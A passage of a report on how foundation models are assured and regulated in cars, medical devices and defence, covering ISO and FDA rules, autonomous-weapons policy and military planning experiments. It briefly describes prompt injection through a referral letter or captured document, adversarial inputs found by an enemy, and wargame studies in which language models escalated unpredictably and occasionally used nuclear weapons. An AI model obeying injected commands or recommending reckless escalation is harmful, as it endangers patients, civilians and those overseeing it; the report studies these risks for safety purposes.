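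A joint standard could narrow the gap. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint working group drafting one, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It is meant to set out a development process that applicants can follow to satisfy either authority. In its 2024 paper, EASA planned to draw partly on this work to complete its list of acceptable methods. The group was still reporting progress at EASA's conference in August 2025. Drafts of the first edition deal with models trained before deployment for a defined task, so even the finished standard would leave most questions about language models to later editions.

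### Three standards for cars

Carmakers rely on three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which cover different reasons why a car might be unsafe.

| Standard | Source of the danger | Example with a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in the electronics or software | A memory fault turns "lock" into "unlock" |
| ISO 21448 | A system that works as built but is not good enough, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways | The assistant takes five seconds to pass on "brake" |
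| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses specific to AI, such as poor training data | The model often misunderstands drivers with a regional accent |

ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means people can hardly prevent the harm. The levels in the standard's table match the sum of these ratings, with 10 giving D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

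Suppose an assistant wrongly switches off lane assistance on a motorway. Severity is 3 because a resulting crash could kill, and exposure is 4 because people often drive on motorways. If fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the crash, controllability is 3 and the function needs ASIL D. If more than 99% could, controllability is 1 and the function needs only ASIL B. As in aviation, an assumption about the human changes how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce.

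Testing this assumption would take many drivers. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers would cope, a carmaker would need to test 299 randomly chosen drivers and find that all of them coped. A test of 20 drivers who all coped would support a claim of only about 86%. The drivers would also need time to get used to a working system before the test.

ISO 21448 fits foundation models better because their typical errors occur without a system fault. It directs engineers to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and to reduce both known and unknown dangerous situations. The unknown set is very large for a system that accepts any sentence. Feakins and colleagues apply the standard to delay, which was a serious problem in their test of spoken driving commands.

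ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI to the other two. In its short treatment of value alignment, the term means that a system behaves in line with human values and with what people expect it to do. Feakins and colleagues examine five methods that the standard suggests for achieving this:

- Adversarial testing can take place on the general model or in the car, and only the second kind shows how the model behaves with that car's instructions and controls.
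- An ethical framework helps a company to decide what is acceptable, but does not make the model comply.
- Value specification in practice often means telling the model in plain words how to behave, which nobody has yet shown to work in safety-critical products.
- Reward modelling trains the model on judgements about good and bad answers. It is expensive, and usually only the model's developer can do it.
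- Robustness testing requires a well-defined task, which a general assistant lacks.

Feakins and colleagues then try to write a safety argument for a car that a language model steers. The argument addresses one hazard, late steering, with one branch for misaligned behaviour and another for delay. Both branches remain incomplete because the Talk2Drive test showed errors and delays, and because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. Faster models may fix the problem in the delay branch. The misalignment branch needs a definition of aligned behaviour for that particular car, which the standard leaves to the manufacturer.

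### UN rules and driving systems built on foundation models

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, the binding requirements for approving a car come largely from regulations agreed at a United Nations forum rather than from ISO standards, which are not law. The first of these regulations for cars that drive themselves while the driver does something else covered lane keeping on motorways. Countries adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021.

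In January 2026, a UN working party finished a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about seven months after adoption, so this one could not take effect before early 2027. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, let auditors examine how they manage safety, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report how their cars perform in service.

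The safety case makes the draft more flexible than a list of tests would. A manufacturer could seek approval for a foundation model that plans the car's path directly from camera images, without separate programs for recognising objects and planning. The manufacturer would have to explain why its evidence is sufficient, and the approval authority would have to be able to judge that explanation.

The model's written reasons would be weak evidence, because they were only loosely tied to the car's path in tests by Manalu and colleagues. Track tests measure the car's behaviour directly, but only in situations that the testers thought of. Reports from cars in service could reveal other situations, at some risk to the public.

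Another UN regulation requires manufacturers to control software updates and to check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, but it was written for software in the vehicle. If a voice assistant sends each request to a vendor's server, the vendor could change the model without changing any code in the car. A manufacturer can limit the effect of such changes by letting the model reach safety-relevant functions only through a fixed program on board.

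### Remote assistants

Driverless taxis still depend on people. When a car cannot find a way past a blocked lane, it can alert someone in a control centre, who looks at the camera images and suggests a route while the car continues to drive itself. European Union rules from 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles allow this kind of "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle but not drive it.

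Remote assistants cannot replace the driver in the ISO 26262 ratings, because they may be busy and their answers arrive late. The car must be able to reach a safe state by itself and rely on remote help only to get moving again.

Availability can be the weakest part of remote assistance. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant a minute to answer. On average, about 17 assistants would be busy. If every car sent a request at once, 20 assistants would need 50 minutes to answer them all. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's taxis sent a surge of requests for confirmation, and the company said that delayed answers contributed to congestion. Although each request was a precaution, the cars together blocked streets that emergency vehicles might have needed. A safety case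 that considered only one car and one assistant would have missed this hazard.

A foundation model could shorten the queue by summarising each scene for the assistant, for example as "delivery van blocking the lane, no oncoming traffic", so that the assistant could answer in seconds. But if the model overlooked a cyclist, the summary would omit the cyclist, and a hurried assistant might approve the route without studying the images. The operator could measure how often this happens by planting errors at the busiest times, when assistants are most tempted to trust the summaries.

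## Approval of generative AI in medical devices

Medical device rules leave out some of the software that helps to treat patients, whereas aviation rules cover all the software that helps to fly an airliner. In the United States, a company can sell some clinical assistants without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), depending partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons for their advice.

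### When clinical software is a device

Congress drew the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
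2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A US version of AI Consult, the assistant in the Kenyan clinics, would probably meet the first two criteria because its input is typed notes. If it also analysed chest X-rays, that function would be a device. It would fail the third criterion if it advised patients directly, because that criterion covers only advice to professionals.

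Software that gives one specific answer also fails the third criterion in principle. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that suggests a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider, much like the recommendation of amoxicillin for the three-year-old with pneumonia. Another is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a proposed diagnosis. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey says the guidance could open the way for wider use of language models in radiology.

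### Explainability as a legal boundary

Under the fourth criterion, whether an assistant explains its advice can affect whether it is a device. Two assistants could run on the same model and give the same advice, but one that shows only "give amoxicillin" might be a device when the other is not. If the other also shows the guideline it applied and the findings that matched, a clinician can review the basis for its advice.

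The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by explaining in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected data. A warning such as "No allergy information received" would do this, and would have helped the physician in the earlier example.

Companies that use closed models will struggle to follow the guidance's recommendation to describe the underlying data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients. They may use another approach if it still allows independent review. The most promising alternative is probably to base the advice on retrieved guideline pages and show those pages to the clinician. This works for a dose but not for a whole diagnosis. The guidance gives little help here, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision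 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, which may differ from what they actually do. The FDA says that some developers may need usability tests, but it sets no limit on how much wrong advice users may accept. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled trained physicians even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A fluent explanation could therefore help keep a product outside FDA review without making its users better at catching errors.

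### A stroke in the emergency department

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with slurred speech and sudden weakness on one side. A clot-dissolving drug works better the sooner he gets it, but it can cause fatal bleeding. An AI assistant recommends the drug, links to the right guideline page and lists the findings that support its advice.

This assistant is a device, however well it explains its recommendations. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The same assistant could fall outside the device rules if it only suggested ways to prevent another stroke at a routine appointment a month later. The FDA similarly distinguishes software that predicts a patient's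 future risk of a heart attack or similar event from software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

The principle is sound, since nobody can check an explanation they have no time to read. But Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". The median consultation in the Kenyan trial took only 11 minutes. Although a consultation of that length would not usually be called an emergency, a busy clinician might have no more time to check the advice than the FDA assumes in urgent cases.

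### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold legally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Public statements conflict on whether any authorised device uses a language model. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance of what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models, as reported in McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, but none enabled by generative AI.

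FDA records largely explain the conflict. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters the treatment plan, including the maximum dose and the rule for changing it. The patient reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent". The software calculates the next dose from the plan. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December as equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin calculator without the chat and voice functions. The company did no clinical testing.

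Neither the clearance letter nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model, and the agency's database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The FDA has cleared a device that, according to its maker, uses a language model to talk to patients, but the records do not show that it has cleared a language model to choose a treatment. The spokesperson's statement would make sense if the agency regards UpDoc as a calculator that collects its data through conversation.

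This design resembles the runtime limits that safety engineers favour, because a conventional program controls the dangerous step, calculating the dose. But if the agent registers "one-thirteen" as "one-thirty", the calculator will base the dose on the wrong reading. The software limits each dose adjustment to 20% by default, which reduces the possible harm, but the decision summary gives no error rate for spoken entries.

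Other generative products are at an earlier stage. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given tools that draft radiology reports or analyse pathology images "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review. A pilot scheme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

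### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such products. The paper contains no requirements for companies to meet. Its web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

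The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which can be only giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the software only provides information. For software that acts alone, prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

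Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would judge software by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as mere information. The agency would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general facts may end with instructions. It would count sending too many people to hospital as a failure too, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and loss of trust among the possible results.

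If the US version of AI Consult were a device, its recommendation of amoxicillin would be information that directs an action. Its position on the other axis is harder to settle because the same text box is used for cases where an error usually does limited harm, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, and cases where an error can kill, such as a missed case of meningitis. The company could describe each function separately or position the whole product according to its most dangerous function.

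It might also ask for credit because a clinician reviews the advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the consequences axis should reflect the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer. That is reasonable only if the reviewer catches errors. Clinicians in Kenya at least partly adopted more than half of the potentially harmful recommendations, so the FDA would need to see measurements of how often reviewers catch errors before giving much credit.

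The grid also leaves three questions open, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026): whether a function is a device at all, how much evidence each part of the grid calls for, and how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The first question matters most for AI Consult, because the scheme might not apply to it at all if clinicians can review the basis of its advice.

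### Ten elements of a benchmark

Before approval, the FDA would first want a benchmark, meaning a large set of tests without patients. The company would test the product as users will receive it, not just the underlying model. The paper lists ten elements, and the company would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. The right-hand column below applies them to the clinical assistant.

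| Element | Possible test for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does it call for urgent care when a child with a cough starts to struggle for breath? |
| Staying within scope | Does it ignore a command hidden in a referral letter, without refusing ordinary questions? |
| Uncertainty and deferral | Does it say when the notes are too thin to support a diagnosis? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it follow the current guideline and avoid penicillins for an allergic child? |
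| Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask about allergies and consider other illnesses? |
| Calculation | Does it get the dose right for the child's weight and query an impossible weight? |
| Communication | Can a tired clinician understand the warning at once? |
| Robustness | Does it give the same advice on repeated runs and when the findings come in a different order? |
| Performance across groups | Is it as accurate for infants and for people who describe symptoms in dialect? |
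| Acting as an agent | Does it stop for approval before an irreversible step? (Needed only if it can order drugs or tests.) |

The FDA lists automation bias under communication. A benchmark can show whether an answer is worded too forcefully, but only a test with clinicians can measure how many of them accept a wrong answer.

Companies would set the passing scores in advance, and the people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Another language model could judge them if it were also independent of both. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy or may not represent real patients.

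Choosing the passing score is itself difficult. For answers with no single correct version, the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". An assistant that only matched the median clinician would be worse than about half of the clinicians it advised, and those clinicians would benefit only if they could tell when to ignore it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) adds that the paper does not explain how developers should write the design requirements from which passing scores normally follow. She thinks this question should have come first.

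### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that a benchmark may not show how a device performs in a clinic. The paper therefore describes five kinds of further evidence, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure to the device.

| Method | What happens | Does it measure clinicians' response to the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' data | No |
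| Shadow deployment | It runs during real care, but staff do not see its output | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Only if clinicians use the device in the session |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Not directly, because judging an output differs from acting on it |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes, if clinicians use the device as they would in practice |

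Not every device would need a prospective study. But the safety of an assistant that advises clinicians depends on how they use its advice, which the cheaper methods do not test. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA also considers evaluating the clinician and the device together, as a human-AI team. This would suit the assistant far better than scoring the model alone.

AI Consult already has the two most demanding kinds of evidence, from the physicians' review of its records and from the randomised trial. A US applicant would still have to show that the results from Kenyan clinical officers apply to US physicians, who have different training, patients and guidelines.

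### Monitoring and the master file

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmark periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before approval tests only one version of the model, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

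This is true, but patients are harmed when monitoring finds errors late. Suppose clinics using the assistant see 2,500 patients a week, physicians review 50 of those visits, and the assistant makes a dangerous error in one visit in 1,000. On average, the reviewers would find one such error every 20 weeks, by which time about 50 patients would have received dangerous advice. Monitoring is a better substitute for prior evidence about common, minor errors than about rare, serious ones. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

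Under another proposal, a model developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential "master file" describing the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and how the developer will announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device company that uses the model could refer to the file in its own application. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the maker of a gel capsule telling the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company that uses it.

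The file would not count as approval of the model for any use, and the device company would still have to prove that its product is safe. The company might also never see the file, so the regulator could know about a weakness that the company's engineers had no chance to design around. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A large hospital system or device maker could create an incentive by refusing to buy models that have no file.

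### A licence for software

The FDA bases this approach on how medicine assesses physicians. Medical boards combine exams with supervised practice and later reassessment, and the public relies on the result even though no physician is tested on every patient they might meet. A model that accepts any question poses the same problem, because no one can test it on every question. A shared exam would also let reviewers compare products, which is difficult when each company designs its own tests.

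The comparison is weak because an exam score means something different for a person than for a model. A physician who passes has usually also spent years with patients, and the skills the exam samples tend to go together in people. Tests by Afolabi and colleagues showed that a model can do very well on exam questions and still follow a planted hint to a wrong answer. The Chamber of Commerce also objects that "competency" suggests general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks.

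A physician's abilities also change slowly, whereas a vendor can replace a model overnight. Innolitics has proposed repeating a test every night to detect unannounced changes, which would help if the test included enough of the kinds of case the model had got worse at. The FDA already lets companies agree some changes with it in advance. UpDoc's plan allows new insulin products, languages and ways to enter data, but does not list replacing the model behind the conversation. A bad update could affect more patients than one physician's new bad habit, because it could reach every clinic that uses the model on the same day.

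A licence also does not measure how well a physician works with a particular colleague. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained little from using a model that outperformed them. The FDA could therefore license a model that gives excellent advice but improves no decisions. A test of a device's own competence is much more relevant when the device acts alone.

### The comments and what may follow

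The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might currently describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

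In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This is largely right for the model and the interface. But a developer cannot control whether a clinic gives its staff time to check the tool's advice, so the clinic has to keep some of the responsibility.

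The FDA plans to develop a policy, but it had not published draft guidance by early December 2026. Covington notes that the agency took a similar route with AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, developers may learn more about what the agency will accept from individual clearances, such as UpDoc's, than from the current discussion paper.

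### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is a device even if a clinician can review every reason for its advice. The regulation has no exemption like the FDA's fourth criterion. Rule 11 puts software that informs such decisions in at least Class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent "notified body". The software is in Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The AI Act will add requirements for these devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the device rules to put some software in lower classes.

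In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older European law, which puts much software in Class I and lets manufacturers certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one adapted or directed to a medical purpose probably is. A company that keeps its assistant outside FDA review by showing clinicians its sources would probably still have to register it as a device in Britain, and would need a notified body's certificate to sell it in Germany.

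## Assurance of foundation models in defence

Makers of aircraft and medical devices usually have to convince an external authority that their products are safe, but a defence ministry often writes the requirements for an AI system, buys it, tests it, accepts the remaining risk and then uses it. Enemies will try to make the system fail, and much of the safety evidence is secret. Some of the harm that the system helps to cause is intended, so the safety argument also has to cover whether people can use the system lawfully.

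### Who accepts the risk

The US armed forces manage safety risks under Military Standard 882E. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and the level of remaining risk determines who may accept it. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, while a high risk goes to the service's most senior acquisition official, but both work for the department that wants the system.

The standard also rates software by how much control it has over a hazard. Software that only gives an operator safety-related information for a decision counts as "influential", and a planning assistant would probably fall into this category. Engineers have to test influential software thoroughly but analyse only its requirements and architecture, even if the worst result is catastrophic. Software that acts without anyone being able to intervene also needs an analysis of its detailed design and code.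 As in aviation, confidence in the human check reduces the evidence that engineers have to produce.

The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 and to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned forces, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team setting up the command plans to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress by the end of December. If it gets those powers, the command could be responsible both for buying systems quickly and for judging whether they are ready.

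The Pentagon has an internal critic, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

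Secrecy makes outside criticism harder. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders standard methods for testing national security AI "at appropriate classification levels", and a classified annex. The secrecy is reasonable because a list of inputs that fool a model would help an enemy. But a safety case needs independent critics, so a ministry could appoint security-cleared reviewers from another service or an allied country.

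### Intended harm and an enemy who chooses the inputs

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows. Reducing such failures does not require eliminating all risk by never firing.

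This definition suits a missile that misses its target better than it suits a planning model that gives bad advice, because bad advice can change what the commander intends. If the model misidentifies a school as a barracks, the missile may hit exactly the building the commander chose. The clause on civilian harm would probably still cover the result, but a test of the missile would find no fault.

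Lawful use is also hard to test with a benchmark. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Competent military lawyers can disagree about a case, so a benchmark question may have no single right answer. Testers could still check whether a model reports the facts lawyers need, such as whether a hospital is near the target.

Failure-free testing is weaker evidence when there is an enemy, because it assumes that test cases resemble future inputs, and an enemy looks for inputs that fail. Suppose a model misreads one input in 10,000. An enemy with a copy of the model who tries 30,000 independent variations has about a 95% chance of finding one that the model misreads, and can then use it repeatedly. Larwood and colleagues note that such attacks exploit models whose output changes greatly when the input changes slightly, and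 that this weakness may be unavoidable. With a language model, the attack could be a prompt injection in a captured document.

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of weapon systems against enemies who adapt, and tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the AI quickly. A department that uses a closed model can change the model's instructions or filter its inputs within hours, but only the vendor can fully retrain it. Every fix needs new tests to show that it has not weakened a critical safety feature, so the department has to prepare those tests before a war begins.

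### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, identify and prioritise them.

| What the model does | Position under the 2023 directive | Approval by senior officials |
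|---|---|---|
| Proposes flight routes or courses of action | Outside it, unless the model is part of a weapon system | No |
| Suggests or ranks targets within a weapon system, and an operator selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects and engages targets by itself | Autonomous | Before development and again before use, with exceptions |

Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they strike incoming objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but they still need testing, operator training and a legal review.

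A language model that only advises planners therefore falls largely outside the directive. The directive applies once the model helps to pick targets inside a weapon system, but senior review is not required as long as an operator formally makes the selection. The directive sets no threshold at which an operator who approves nearly every suggestion no longer counts as selecting the targets. EASA's levels for aviation have the same weakness.

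*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions, when the software that commands them may be making the lethal choice. It proposes to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a real gap, but it would still not clearly cover a model if an officer approves its every recommendation, however brief the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse.

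The directive's future is uncertain. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or restricted human judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

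### British policy and the legal review of weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI rather than specifically to weapons, so it covers a planning assistant that the US directive largely leaves out. It implements five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of their projects. However, JSP 936 is internal policy, and the ministry itself judges whether its projects comply.

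Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds the United Kingdom. The United States has not ratified it but reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

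It is unclear whether an advisory language model counts as a means or method of warfare. Such a model can recommend targets, unlike a map, which also influences what an army attacks but is not reviewed as a weapon. The case for review is strongest when a model's recommendations go into a strike list with few changes. Lawyers would then need to know which version of the model they were reviewing and which updates were large enough to require another review.

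### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Officials often describe this as a rule that a person must always be in the loop, and a department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the directive says so. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth. The text supports Horowitz, since it defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further human input and provides a way to approve them.

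The standard may also be weakening. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo on AI from January "apparently" removed the requirement, though Human Rights Watch campaigns against such weapons. The Senate committee's draft would put the requirement into law and specify that operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and must have adequate data to monitor it. The draft needs more than the committee's approval to become law.

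British policy uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves room for interpretation. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, finds three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners. It offers draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

A flexible standard is reasonable, since a missile defence system may have seconds to act and a planning staff may have days, but it gives no assurance if nobody can fail it. For a model that advises on targets, the department could state in advance how long an officer has for each decision and which sources the officer must check without the model's help. It could also set the share of planted errors that officers must catch. The West Point cadets who followed wrong advice in a simple aircraft recognition task show why the department should measure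 whether officers catch errors rather than assume that they do.

### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on military staff and AI planners comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second sprint brought military operators and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks in August 2025. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working without machines. The Department of War reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

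With around 300 solutions for each problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions and show the officer a few. The ranking would then largely determine which solution the officer chooses, so the safety argument has to cover it as well.

One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. Because one change can make this much difference, any approval should apply only to the exact version that the Air Force tested.

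In the third sprint, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the scenario involved several services and was not one that Air Force training typically covers. Both planners and tools might do better on a familiar problem, but the gap between them could be smaller in ordinary work.

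These figures compare machines with people, although the sprints are about teaming. A commander also needs to know how many plans are sound after staff have worked on them with the tool, and how many of the tool's bad plans staff accept. A later sprint could include some deliberately faulty plans among the good ones and measure both. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is more cautious about the second sprint than the Air Force's press release. It quotes a conference speaker who still wanted a person to decide whether a recommendation was right.

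### Language models in wargames

A viable plan can still be a bad one if it starts a larger war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the discussion.

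Those models, such as GPT-4, are now outdated, and their results are weak evidence of how often a current model would recommend escalation, but the method is still useful. A military staff could give its planning model the same crisis 100 times with small changes in wording. If 60 runs advised waiting and 40 advised a strike, the commander should see that split, because any single answer would look like a firm recommendation.

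### Maven and the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast AI-supported targeting has become. Newsweek reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CSIS describes Maven as intelligence and targeting software, and says that the Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March.

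One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

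None of these accounts establishes that a language model selected the school, ranked it as a target or summarised the intelligence about it. They also do not establish what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens or how long they had to decide. The case is therefore evidence that a human decision at the end of the process did not prevent the deaths, but not that Claude or Maven caused them.

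Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself rule out a real check of each target, provided somebody assigns enough people to the work. Many people can check targets in parallel, and staff may have prepared some targets long before the war. If comparing a target with recent images took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work, or 14 people on duty around the clock. An armed force that can strike 1,000 targets a day can staff that.

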